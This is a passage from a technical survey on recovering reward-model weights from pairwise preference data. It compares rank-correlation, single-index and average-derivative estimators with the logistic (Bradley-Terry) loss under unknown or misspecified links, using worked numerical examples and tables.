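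Another index $t$ can equal this AUC only if it makes the same guess as $t^*$ for almost all pairs of comparisons with different values of $p$, so $t$ must be larger whenever $t^*$ is. Comparisons with the same $t$ must then have the same $t^*$, so $t^* = m(t)$ for some nondecreasing function $m$. Conversely, any such $t$ reaches the maximum, because its order can differ from that of $t^*$ only by separating comparisons with equal true differences, and for those either guess is right half the time.

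Because of this last freedom, the AUC does not use all the information in the choice probabilities. Suppose four responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under a common link, the equal win rates between neighbouring responses imply that the gaps between their rewards are equal. But rewards of 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.2 have the same AUC, because they break ties between gaps without reversing the order of any two. If the responses are rich enough to satisfy the condition in Kallus's identification theorem, this freedom disappears and only positive multiples of the true index remain.

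Kallus's proof also leads to a formula for the cost of a wrong ranking. If half the labels are 1 and $t$ has no ties,

$$\mathrm{AUC}(t^*) - \mathrm{AUC}(t) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|p(u) - p(v)| \cdot \mathbf{1}\{t \text{ puts } u \text{ and } v \text{ in the wrong order}\}\Big].$$

Ranking a 90% comparison below a 60% one incurs a much larger penalty than ranking a 61% comparison below a 60% one. The corresponding formula for maximum score used each probability's distance from one half.

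### What ranking adds to the signs

Consider again the example in which the features are the number of sources and the number of worked examples. Response $y_1$ won 55% of the time with a feature difference of (1, −1), 48% with (1, −2) and 51% with (2, −3). The median condition put the ratio of the weights, $w_1/w_2$, between 1.5 and 2. Reversing the second difference gives (−1, 2) with a win rate of 52%, so a common link requires

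$$w_1 - w_2 \;>\; 2w_2 - w_1 \;>\; 2w_1 - 3w_2 \;>\; 0.$$

The ratio must now lie between 1.5 and 1.67. The new upper limit comes from 52% being higher than 51%, and it would take about 20,000 comparisons of each kind for the observed difference between these two rates to reach two standard errors.

Ranking comparisons by how often the better response wins can also recover the shape of the reward, which the signs alone don't determine. If the reward is $q + aq^2$ for a response of quality $q$ between 0 and 1, every $a$ above −1/2 predicts the same winners. With $a = 0$, the reward rises by the same amount from quality 0 to 0.5 as from 0.5 to 1, so the better response wins equally often in both comparisons. With $a = 10$, the reward rises by 3 and then by 8, so the better response wins the second comparison more often. Matzkin's *A Nonparametric Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* applies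 Han's criterion to a class of functions instead of linear indices. The functions must be increasing and concave, and doubling all the inputs must double the output. Her estimator converges to the true function without assuming a form for the link.

### Conditions for linear rewards

*On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions* (Fan, Fang Han and colleagues, 2019) puts much the same conditions on the features as Manski did for maximum score. It also requires the noise to be independent of the features, which is a much stronger condition than the median condition.

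Rank correlation assumes less than maximum score in one respect, because it doesn't need $F(0) = 1/2$. Suppose $y_1$ is always the response shown first, and annotators treat it as if its reward were 0.5 higher. The probability that it wins is $F(t^* + 0.5)$, which still increases with $t^*$, so the true index still has the highest AUC. Maximum score would go wrong, because a first response that is worse by 0.3 would usually win. The version of rank correlation that adds winners' leads does need a symmetric link, and randomizing the order of presentation restores that symmetry.

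The outcome doesn't have to be binary either. *Essays on the Econometric Theory of Rank Regressions* (Subbotin, 2008) describes a family of rank estimators that apply to binary choices, censored outcomes and durations. Fan and colleagues include ordered responses. If annotators recorded whether $y_1$ was much worse, slightly worse, slightly better or much better, any two comparisons with different grades could contribute a term to Han's sum.

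### Why the error shrinks at the root-n rate

Sherman (1993) proved in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* that the estimated weights converge at the root-n rate and are approximately normally distributed in large samples. The objective is a step function, like that of maximum score, but its steps are far smaller and more numerous.

In 1,000 comparisons with two independent standard normal feature differences, turning the weights by 5 degrees changes the predicted winner in about 28, so only those can change the accuracy. The same turn reverses the order of about 13,900 of the 499,500 pairs of comparisons. Maximum score compares each index with a single threshold, zero, while rank correlation uses the index of every other comparison as a threshold. Kallus attributes rank correlation's faster rate to this averaging over many thresholds.

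The formal argument splits the objective into three parts:

$$\text{objective} = \text{expected value} + \text{average of one term per comparison} + \text{remainder}.$$

The term for a comparison labelled 1 depends on the probability that its index exceeds that of a randomly drawn comparison labelled 0. If the index has a smooth density, this probability varies smoothly with the weights, even though the ordering of any two comparisons changes in jumps. The remainder contains these jumps, and Sherman showed that it is negligible near the true weights.

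At a small angle $\delta$ from the true weights, the share of wrongly ordered pairs of comparisons is of order $\delta$, and so is the typical difference between their win probabilities. The expected loss of AUC is therefore of order $\delta^2$, as it was for accuracy. But the random error is now of order $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\delta/n}$. The two are equal when

$$\delta^2 \approx \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \approx n^{-1/2}.$$

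Rank correlation is much more precise than maximum score in the earlier example with normal noise. The large-sample variance formula gives its estimated angle a standard deviation of 2.7 degrees with 1,000 comparisons and 0.087 degrees with a million, compared with 6.8 and 0.68 degrees for maximum score. Rank correlation's errors are only about 5% larger than those of maximum likelihood with the correct probit link. Sherman found that rank correlation generally falls short of the best precision possible with an unknown link, and the loss can be greater in other settings.

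The common link makes this rate possible. Under the median condition alone, no regular estimator can reach it.

### Many features

These results assume that the number of features stays fixed as the data grow. Fan and colleagues let that number, $p$, grow too. They find that if $p/n$ shrinks to zero, the total error in the weights is of order $\sqrt{p/n}$, which is the best possible rate even for linear regression. With 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{p/n}$ is 0.2.

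Confidence intervals are harder to justify when $p$ is large. The proof that the estimates are approximately normal requires $p$ to grow more slowly than about $n^{1/6}$, which is only 10 when $n$ is a million. Maximum likelihood with a known link usually requires $p$ to grow more slowly than $n^{1/2}$, which is 1,000 for the same $n$.

Simulations suggest that the stricter requirement is not just a weakness of the proof. Fan and colleagues simulated binary choices with one to four unknown weights and 100 to 400 observations. With two weights, the intervals needed about 400 observations to be reliable. Tests rejected normality in every case except the one with a single weight and 400 observations. Each search started from the true weights, so failed searches are an unlikely explanation.

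If only a few features matter, a developer can restrict how many the reward uses. Shin and Todorov (2021), in *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, consider choosing the best $s$ of $p$ features. The expected share of correctly ordered observations falls short of the share under the best such choice by at most order $\sqrt{s \log(\max(p, n))/n}$. The number of candidate features $p$ can therefore far exceed the number of comparisons $n$. This result concerns how well the reward ranks comparisons and doesn't guarantee accurate weights.

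### Computing the estimate

Evaluating the objective directly means checking every pair of comparisons, which is about 5 billion pairs for a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. Sorting the comparisons by index reduces the work to order $n \log n$. Finding the maximum is harder, because gradient methods fail, as they do for the maximum score estimator, and there can be many local maxima.

Shin and Todorov turn the search into a mixed-integer program. They replace each indicator in the sum with a variable $b_{ij}$ that must be 0 or 1, and add the constraint

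$$(b_{ij} - 1)M < \theta \cdot (d_i - d_j) \leq b_{ij} M$$

for a large number $M$. The constraint forces $b_{ij}$ to be 1 exactly when comparison $i$ has the larger index. The objective is now a sum of these variables, so a solver can fix some of them, let the rest take any value between 0 and 1, and find an upper bound by linear programming. If the bound is no better than the best solution so far, the solver discards every combination that includes those fixed values. It can also stop early and report how far its solution could be from the maximum.

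In a test that used seven variables to predict whether 100 married women had jobs, the method found weights with an AUC of about 0.86 within ten minutes. A standard local search stopped at about 0.83 and gave the number of older children a positive effect on employment, whereas the better solution gave it a negative effect. A random sampling method came close to the better solution in two seconds but gave no bound on the remaining error.

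In the simulations with binary outcomes, the solver usually proved that it had found the maximum. With 400 observations and 10 features, it typically ran out of time, though its solution was within 0.3% of the best possible value. Preference datasets are far larger. Neural reward models also need an objective with a useful gradient, so developers would have to replace its steps with a smooth loss, which changes what they are maximising.

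### When the noise differs from pair to pair

Rank correlation treats a high win rate as evidence of a large reward gap, which can be wrong, as in the examples of the typo and the essays. If the noise varies between comparisons as it does there, the estimator converges at the root-n rate to the wrong weights, and more data make those weights look more certain.

To see how serious this can be, suppose fixing a typo is worth 0.1, a better argument is worth 1, and three kinds of comparison are equally common:

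| Comparison | True gap | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Same essay, with and without the typo | 0.1 | 99% |
| Better and worse argument, no typos | 1 | 60% |
| Better argument with the typo, worse argument without it | 0.9 | 58% |

These figures satisfy the median condition. The true weights predict the more frequent winner in all three rows, so their accuracy is 72%, the highest possible. But their AUC is only 0.64, because they give the largest gaps to the comparisons with the lowest win rates. Weights of 1 for the typo and 0.6 for the argument have an AUC of 0.80, even though they predict the wrong winner in the third row, which lowers their accuracy to 67%. No weights that predict all three winners correctly have an AUC above 0.73.

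Ranking has therefore reversed the order of two responses, as well as distorting the sizes of the gaps. We can't detect the reversal from the AUC, which is higher for the wrong weights. Maximum score would use the third row to give the argument more weight than the typo. When the median condition is all we can defend, only the sign of each reward difference is identified, and accuracy is the right criterion for finding it.

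Comparing the two estimates partly checks the assumptions that the reward is linear and that all comparisons share one link. If both hold, the estimates should predict the same winners in a large sample. If ranking is clearly less accurate, as in the fall from 72% to 67% here, that would be evidence that the noise varies or that the form of the reward is wrong. Equal accuracy wouldn't prove that both assumptions hold, because varying noise can distort the gaps without changing their signs.

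A developer may know what makes the noise vary. Fan and colleagues describe an estimator that Abrevaya and Shin designed to allow for a chosen variable's unknown effect on the outcome. It gives weight only to pairs of observations with similar values of that variable. The same approach could help here. If the noise depends only on how alike two responses are, we could rank typo corrections against other small edits, and essay comparisons against other comparisons of quite different texts. Each group could then have its own link. All the groups would still help estimate the same weights if the reward is linear, but with a flexible reward, each group's reward gaps could have their own unknown scale, as with the poems and proofs.

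## Single-index estimators: fitting the reward and the link together

Rank correlation finds the weights without estimating the link, but another group of methods estimates both. For each candidate set of weights $\theta$, we compute the index $\theta \cdot d_i$ of every comparison, fit a curve that predicts the chance that $y_1$ wins from the index, and measure how well it fits the choices. We then choose the candidate with the best fit. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the features affect the choice only through one number. The curve has one input however many features there are, so it is fairly easy to estimate.

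The fitted curve gives choice probabilities, which ranking does not. Some of these estimators also have the lowest large-sample error possible for a regular estimator when the link is unknown.

### Cosslett's likelihood

Cosslett (1983), in *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model*, proposed maximising the likelihood over the weights and the link together. The link can be any distribution function, which means any nondecreasing curve from 0 to 1. He proved that both estimates converge to the truth.

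For fixed weights, the likelihood depends on the link only through its values at the observed indices. The inner step is therefore to sort the comparisons by index and choose probabilities $p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_n$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big( z_i \log p_i + (1 - z_i) \log (1 - p_i) \Big).$$

The solution is isotonic regression, which is also the nondecreasing fit with the smallest squared error. A simple procedure finds it by first setting each $p_i$ equal to its label. Whenever a value is larger than the next one, the procedure merges the two into a block and sets the block's value to the average of its labels. It keeps merging neighbouring blocks this way until the values never decrease.

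Suppose sorting six comparisons by one candidate's index gives the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Only the third and fourth are out of order, so pooling gives 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1, 1. The four unpooled labels each have a fitted probability of 1 and contribute nothing to the log-likelihood, which is $2\log(1/2)$, or −1.39. Another candidate's index gives the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Averaging the second and third gives 1/2, which is still larger than the fourth label, 0, so all three merge into a block with value 1/3. The log-likelihood is $\log(1/3) + 2\log(2/3)$, or −1.91, so we prefer the first candidate.

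Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Current Status Linear Regression*, describe the same step graphically. The fitted probabilities are the slopes of a string stretched tightly underneath the points in a plot of the labels' running total against their position.

Rank correlation would also rank the first candidate higher, but the two criteria can disagree, as they do for the orders 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Of the 16 ways to pair a 1 with a 0, the first order puts four in the wrong order and the second puts three, so the second has the higher AUC. Cosslett's criterion favours the first, with a log-likelihood of −2.50 against −2.77, because a link that gives $y_1$ a 20% chance at the low end fits the single stray 1 quite well.

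This procedure doesn't guarantee a symmetric link. A developer who wants $F(t) = 1 - F(-t)$ can enter each comparison a second time with the responses swapped, which makes the isotonic fit symmetric. The copies add no information, so they shouldn't count towards the sample size.

The likelihood, like the AUC, is a step function of the weights, so it has no useful gradient. Kallus, who adapts the method to language models, warns that fitting the link this way can make the objective rough.

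### Smooth links

Ichimura (1991), in *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models*, uses a smooth curve instead. (The journal version appeared in 1993.) Write $t_i = \theta \cdot d_i$. The fitted probability for comparison $i$ is a weighted average of the labels of the other comparisons,

$$\hat G_\theta(t_i) = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} K\big((t_i - t_j)/h\big)\, z_j}{\sum_{j \neq i} K\big((t_i - t_j)/h\big)},$$

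where the kernel $K$ gives the most weight to comparisons with a similar index, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how similar they must be. The estimator minimises the sum of $(z_i - \hat G_\theta(t_i))^2$.

This works because comparisons with the same index under the correct candidate all have the same choice probability, so their labels differ only because of noise. Under a wrong candidate, comparisons with the same index can have different true reward gaps. For example, if half have a true choice probability of 90% and half 60%, the curve can only predict 75% for all of them. The expected squared error is then 0.1875, compared with 0.165 when the index separates the two halves. At a wrong candidate, $\hat G_\theta$ averages over such mixtures, so it does not estimate the link.

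Ichimura's method doesn't require the link to be increasing, so it doesn't determine the sign of the weights. Flipping the sign of every weight and mirroring the link gives an equally good fit, and a developer would choose the version in which the link increases. The noise can also depend on the features, but only through the index, so annotators who become careless when the reward gap is large would cause no problem.

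Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, judge the smooth curve by its likelihood. This gives more weight to comparisons with choice probabilities near 0 or 1, where the labels are less noisy. But a kernel estimate can equal exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the ordered labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and we estimate each probability from one neighbour on either side. Both neighbours of the third comparison are labelled 0, so its estimated probability is 0. Since its label is 1, the log-likelihood is minus infinity. Horowitz, in *Semiparametric Single-Index Models*, describes the remedy of trimming comparisons whose estimated probability is too close to 0 or 1. Cosslett (2005), in *Efficient Estimation of Semiparametric Models by Smoothed Maximum Likelihood*, later smoothed the likelihood too, to make it easier to maximise.

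Ichimura compared his estimator with others on simulated binary choices that depended on two features. The table shows each estimator's root mean square error for a weight whose true value was −2.

| Estimator | Normal features, normal noise | Exponential features, heavy-tailed noise | Exponential features, skewed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit maximum likelihood | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Rank correlation | 0.34 | 0.71 | 1.32 |
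| Ichimura's least squares | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Maximum score | 0.76 | 1.87 | 1.64 |

Least squares is clearly better only in the last column, where the noise is skewed. That advantage doesn't carry over to comparisons of responses in random order, because the link is then symmetric, which rules out skewed noise. The table is somewhat unfair to least squares, though. Ichimura searched for the weight between −50 and 50, whereas the other figures come from earlier work by Cosslett, who started his search between −2.5 and −1.5.

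### Average derivatives

The methods so far require a search over candidate weights, and the objective may have several local maxima or minima. Powell, Stock and Stoker (1989), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Index Coefficients*, avoid the search. If $p(d) = F(\theta \cdot d)$ is the chance that $y_1$ wins, its gradient is

$$\nabla p(d) = F'(\theta \cdot d)\, \theta.$$

The link affects the length of this gradient but not its direction, which is always that of $\theta$. Any weighted average of the gradients therefore gives $\theta$ up to scale, unless the same weighted average of $F'$ is zero.

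Estimating the gradient of an unknown function at every point would be difficult, but one choice of weighting makes it unnecessary. Powell and colleagues weight each gradient by $f(d)$, the density of the feature differences. Integration by parts then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(d)\, \nabla p(d)\big] = \int \nabla p(d)\, f(d)^2\, dd = -2 \int p(d)\, f(d)\, \nabla f(d)\, dd = -2\, \mathbb{E}\big[z\, \nabla f(d)\big],$$

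provided the density falls to zero at the edge of its range. The last expression contains only the labels and the slope of the density. We estimate the density with a kernel, compute its slope at each feature difference, multiply by the label and average. If the feature differences are standard normal, $-2\nabla f(d)$ equals $2 f(d)\, d$. The estimate is then a weighted sum of the feature differences in the comparisons that $y_1$ won, with the most weight on pairs of responses with similar features.

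The calculation takes one pass over all pairs of comparisons. But every feature must vary continuously, and no feature can be a function of the others. The density also has as many dimensions as there are features, and Horowitz warns that the estimates may be imprecise when there are many. He describes an iterative improvement by Hristache, Juditsky and Spokoiny, which uses the current estimate of $\theta$ to choose the region for the next round of averaging. The region is narrow along the index and wide in the other directions, because choice probabilities change only along the index.

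### When the choices determine the weights

The link must vary over the range of the index, a condition that fails only if annotators choose at random. As before, the scale of the weights must be fixed by convention. The conditions on the features are more likely to fail than the condition on the link.

At least one feature with a nonzero weight must vary continuously. In the earlier example, the responses differed in their numbers of sources and worked examples, and $y_1$ won 55%, 48% and 51% of the time at three feature differences. For almost any ratio of the two weights, these differences have three distinct indices, so a smooth curve can pass exactly through all three win rates. Ichimura's criterion therefore can't distinguish these ratios, even with unlimited data. Cosslett's criterion requires an increasing link, which narrows the ratio to between 1.5 and 1.67, the same range that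 rank correlation gives.

A continuous feature isn't enough if its range is too narrow. Suppose the lengths of two responses never differ by more than 100 words, and including a summary is worth as much as 250 extra words. A comparison in which only $y_1$ has a summary always has a higher index than one in which both or neither do. We can therefore change the summary's assumed value and shift the upper part of the link to match, without changing any choice probability. From the data, we can learn only that a summary is worth more than 200 words. Ichimura gives a similar example with one continuous and one binary feature.

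Exact linear dependence among the feature differences prevents identification, as it does for maximum score, but nonlinear dependence doesn't always. Ichimura shows that his conditions allow a feature and its square, so under a common link the choices determine $a$ in the reward $q + aq^2$, as they do with rank correlation. The average-derivative method of Powell and colleagues doesn't allow this pair, because it requires the differences to fill a region without gaps, and the differences in $q$ and $q^2$ fill two leaf-shaped regions that meet only at zero.

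### Why the weights converge faster than the link

Groeneboom and Hendrickx study data that record only whether an event, such as the growth of a tumour, has happened by the time of an examination. The mathematics is the same as for comparisons, with the examination time as a feature whose weight is 1. They show that the isotonic estimate of the link has a squared error of order $n^{-2/3}$, so its typical error shrinks only at the cube-root rate. They still use it to estimate the weights at the root-n rate.

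They choose the weights for which the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the features, or as close to this as a step function allows:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n d_i\, \big(z_i - \hat F_\theta(\theta \cdot d_i)\big) \approx 0.$$

They leave out comparisons whose fitted probability is very close to 0 or 1. Within each pooled block the prediction errors add up to zero, so it makes almost no difference if we replace $d_i$ with $d_i - \mathbb{E}[d \mid t_i]$, its deviation from the average feature difference at that index. Now suppose the estimated link is wrong by $e(t)$. The effect on the sum is

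$$-\sum_{i=1}^n \big(d_i - \mathbb{E}[d \mid t_i]\big)\, e(t_i).$$

All comparisons with the same index have the same $e(t)$, and their deviations average to zero, so the error in the link cancels on average. After dividing by $n$, the remainder is of order $n^{-2/3}$, which is smaller than the ordinary sampling error of order $n^{-1/2}$.

The same remainder could cause trouble for Cosslett's estimator. If the weights are wrong by a small angle $\delta$, the expected log-likelihood per comparison falls only by order $\delta^2$. A remainder of order $n^{-2/3}$ could hide this fall whenever $\delta$ is of order $n^{-1/3}$ or less. In the equation above, the same error has an effect of order $\delta$, which is much easier to detect. As of 2016, nobody had proved that Cosslett's estimator reaches the root-n rate. In Groeneboom and Hendrickx's simulations, it had a clearly larger variance than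 their own estimators.

Averaging also explains why the average-derivative method converges quickly. The estimated slope of the density converges slowly at any single point, but the estimate of $\theta$ averages over all the points. Powell and colleagues prove that this average converges at the root-n rate.

### The cost of not knowing the link

Cosslett (1987), in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-Free Estimators*, and Gary Chamberlain a year earlier derived the lowest variance that a regular estimator can have when the link is unknown. The bound depends on the information in one comparison. Write $g(t) = F'(t)^2 / \big(F(t)(1 - F(t))\big)$. The information about the weights is

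$$\mathbb{E}\big[g(t)\, d d^\top\big] \;\text{ with a known link,} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[g(t)\, \mathrm{Cov}(d \mid t)\big] \;\text{ with an unknown one.}$$

When the link is unknown, only the variation in features among comparisons with the same index provides information about the weights $\theta$, because a change in the link's shape could produce the same effect as any other variation in features. This variation is zero in the direction of $\theta$, so the scale of the weights isn't identified.

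In other directions, the precision lost by not knowing the link depends on how well the index predicts the features. In the earlier example with two independent normal feature differences and normal noise, the features at right angles to the index are independent of it, so an efficient estimator loses no precision in large samples. With 1,000 comparisons, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.6 degrees, the same as for a known probit link, compared with 2.7 for rank correlation. The loss is larger when the index predicts the other features through a curved relationship. If such a relationship accounted for half of their variance, estimation without a known link would need about twice as many comparisons.

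Klein and Spady's estimator reaches the bound, and their simulations suggest only modest losses compared with knowing the link. Ichimura's reaches it if we weight each squared error by the inverse of the label's variance. The average-derivative estimator generally doesn't, but Horowitz notes that we can reach the bound by taking one further step from it towards the maximum of the likelihood. Newey and Stoker (1993), in *Efficiency of Weighted Average Derivative Estimators and Index Models*, work out the best weighting of the derivatives when the features have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as the normal.

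The bound applies to large samples and can understate the error in small ones. In the first column of Ichimura's table, knowing the link should make no difference in large samples, but the error of his unweighted estimator was about 55% larger than probit's.

Leaving the link free can change the conclusions drawn from real data. Horowitz describes a model of whether German manufacturers introduced new products, fitted to data on 1,100 firms. With the weight on employment in the product category fixed at 1, a probit model gives total employment in the firm a weight of 0.52, with a standard error of 0.24. The single-index estimate is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.03. The true weight is unknown, but only the probit estimate suggests that firm size matters.

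### Isotron and its successors

Computer scientists approached the same model by asking whether an algorithm can be sure of finding a good solution in reasonable time. Fitting the weights and the link together is not a convex problem, so a local search could get stuck. Kalai and Sastry (2009), in *The Isotron Algorithm*, alternate between isotonic regression and a simple update of the weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \big(z_i - \hat F_\theta(\theta \cdot d_i)\big)\, d_i.$$

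With the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the prediction errors are 0, 0, 1/2, −1/2, 0, 0. The update therefore adds $(d_3 - d_4)/12$ to the weights. This raises the index of the third comparison relative to the fourth, as needed to put them in the right order. Groeneboom and Hendrickx try to bring the sum in this update to zero.

The original guarantee required new data for every update, because isotonic regression can produce an arbitrarily steep link. *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (Kakade et al., 2011) removed this requirement by limiting the slope of the fitted link. It proves that each update reduces the squared distance to the true weights by at least the current squared prediction error, minus a term for sampling noise. The distance can't fall below zero, so the prediction error must become small after enough updates.

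Their bounds also shrink more slowly when the link is unknown. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the squared error of the predicted probabilities shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ with a known link and like $n^{-1/3}$ with an unknown link, or like $n^{-1/4}$ in a version that doesn't depend on the number of features. Halving these bounds takes 4, 8 and 16 times the data, respectively. The bounds apply to predictions, and accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate weights if some features hardly vary.

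*Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that allows any corruption of the labels. Its squared error is at most a constant times the smallest error that any single-index model with an increasing link of limited slope can achieve, plus a small term. The number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of features. It was the first efficient algorithm with such a guarantee for all these links, though it requires the features to be standard normal. Earlier results make it unlikely that any efficient algorithm could bring the constant down to 1.

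The method divides the data into slices within which the index is nearly constant, and no longer alternates between the link and the weights. If the current weights are wrong, the features predict the labels within a slice, and the algorithm combines these patterns from all the slices to find the direction in which to turn the weights. If the labels are uncorrupted, the patterns disappear once the weights are correct.

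This guarantee may be uninformative when each label is a single annotator's choice. If the better response wins 75% of the time in every pair, even predicting the true probabilities gives a squared error of 0.1875. Predicting 50% for every pair gives an error of 0.25, so any constant factor above 1.33 allows a result no better than guessing. The guarantee would be more useful if each label were the average of many annotators' choices, which would reduce OPT. The 2011 result already covers the ordinary randomness of choices under a common link.

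In *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the root-n rate by maximising a smooth concave objective, without estimating the link. To do so, they assume that the mean of each feature, given the index, is proportional to the index.

### When harder prompts make choices noisier

All the estimators that fit a link assume that one link applies to every comparison. Suppose instead that half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and that the difference in noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1 on easy prompts and 3 on hard ones. The better response wins at these rates:

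| Reward gap | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 63% | 74% |
| 2 | 98% | 75% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 84% | 92% |

If the feature differences have the same distribution on easy and hard prompts, the estimators still find the right weights. The average in the last column rises with the reward gap, so it is a common link for the pooled data. Only the predicted probabilities for individual prompts are wrong. At a reward gap of 1, the average is 74%, but no individual prompt has that probability.

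The estimated weights are wrong when difficulty is related to the features. In an extreme case, responses to easy prompts differ only in clarity, responses to hard prompts differ only in correctness, and one unit of either adds 1 to the true reward. The choice probabilities are then $\Phi(\text{clarity difference})$ on easy prompts and $\Phi(\text{correctness difference}/3)$ on hard ones. Weights of 1 for clarity and 1/3 for correctness, with a probit link, fit all of them perfectly, so the error cannot be detected from the fit. But if one response is better than another by 2 in correctness and worse by 1 in clarity, its true reward is higher by 1 while its estimated reward is lower by 1/3.

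If both features vary on both kinds of prompt, a developer can detect the problem by estimating the weights separately for each kind. When only the amount of noise differs, the two estimates should agree up to scale, and one fitted link should be three times as steep as the other. If the estimate from the pooled data has a different direction, the common link is probably the cause. The developer can then rescale the two separate estimates to the same length and average them. Horowitz describes a similar procedure for discrete variables, which estimates the weights at each value of the variable and averages the results.

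This requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the choices, such as the subject of the prompt or an expert's rating. Disagreement among annotators would be a poor measure because annotators also disagree when two responses are almost equally good.

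## What the logistic loss recovers when the link is not logistic

Most developers train reward models on the logistic loss rather than with any of these estimators. Minimizing this loss is maximum likelihood estimation only if the link is logistic. Under any other link, the learned reward function still converges as the data grow, but its limit can depend on which pairs the annotators compared.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

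Suppose $y_1$ truly beats $y_0$ with probability $p$, and a reward model predicts that it wins with probability $q = \sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0))$. The expected logistic loss on this pair is

$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the loss of a perfect prediction, and the second term is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. Training can't change $H(p)$, so with unlimited data it minimises the average KL divergence over all pairs. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that this average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

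If some reward function reproduces every choice probability through the logistic link, training finds it regardless of the weights. Otherwise, training finds a reward function that only approximates those probabilities, and the weights affect which one.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two sets of choice probabilities, only one of which followed the Bradley-Terry model. They chose the sets so that the same Bradley-Terry model was closest to both. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases. But the average error in the predicted probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and only to 6.6 for the other, where more data can't remove the remaining error.

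A developer can guarantee a Bradley-Terry fit without assuming anything about how people choose. Suppose the winner in each comparison comes from one source, such as a strong language model, and the loser comes independently from another, such as a weak one. The comparisons then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources produce the response. A response that the strong model writes three times as often as the weak one gets a reward of $\log 3$, or 1.10. This reward describes the two sources and not anyone's judgement of the responses. The guarantee also disappears if the winner is an edited version of the loser, as with the corrected typo.

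### How a wrong link distorts reward gaps

A developer who assumes a logistic link converts each choice probability $p$ into a reward gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$. The table shows the resulting gaps when the true link is one of the two alternatives described earlier.

| True reward gap | Apparent gap, logistic link with 10% random answers | Apparent gap, probit link (difference ÷ 1.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
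| 2 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 4.67 |

Random answers compress large reward gaps. Because no response can win more than 95% of the time, the logistic loss can't recover a gap larger than 2.94. When the true link is probit, the logistic loss stretches large gaps instead.

These apparent gaps don't add up. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 2 and 4, and annotators answer at random 10% of the time. The two smaller gaps each look like 1.68, which implies a total of 3.36, but the best and worst responses look only 2.65 apart. No reward function can match all three probabilities, so the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair appears:

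| Comparisons in the data | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|
| Only neighbouring responses | 0, 1.68, 3.36 |
| All three pairs equally often | 0, 1.53, 3.05 |
| Best against worst ten times as often as each other pair | 0, 1.36, 2.72 |

The spacing is right in every row, but the scale varies. Two prompts with the same true rewards could therefore get different scales if their comparisons covered different pairs. This is a problem when the prompts share a KL budget.

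Uneven coverage can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose responses A, B, C, D and E have true rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and A with E. The logistic fit estimates each of the three steps of 1 from A to D as 0.885, which puts D 2.66 above A. It estimates the single step of 4 from A to E as 2.65. The reward model therefore ranks D slightly above E, although E would win 70.8% of direct comparisons with D. Checking the fit would not reveal the error, because these rewards match all four observed probabilities exactly.

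The distortion is much smaller when comparisons cover the pairs evenly and the reward gaps are moderate. If three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 0, 0.83 and 2.43. The second gap is 1.92 times the first instead of 2 times, and a KL budget would correct most of the change in scale.

### Linear rewards and elliptical features

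When rewards are linear and all comparisons share the same link, minimizing the logistic loss can still recover the right weights up to scale. This happens if the feature differences have an elliptical distribution, meaning that their density is constant along ellipsoids with the same centre and shape. The normal distribution is one example, and some others have heavier tails.

Write $\theta$ for the true weights, $d$ for the feature difference and $t = \theta \cdot d$ for the true reward gap. When the distribution is elliptical and centred at zero, the average of every feature difference at a given $t$ is proportional to $t$:

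$$\mathbb{E}[d \mid t] = \frac{\Sigma \theta}{\theta^\top \Sigma\, \theta}\, t,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix that sets the shape of the ellipsoids. For any rival weights $b$, we can therefore write

$$b \cdot d = a t + w, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w \mid t] = 0,$$

for some number $a$. The rival's index is a multiple of the true gap plus a term $w$ that averages to zero at every $t$.

Now consider the expected log-likelihood of predicting with an index $u$ when the true gap is $t$:

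$$s_t(u) = F(t) \log \sigma(u) + (1 - F(t)) \log \sigma(-u).$$

This is a strictly concave function of $u$. By Jensen's inequality, adding noise to the argument of a concave function lowers its average, so

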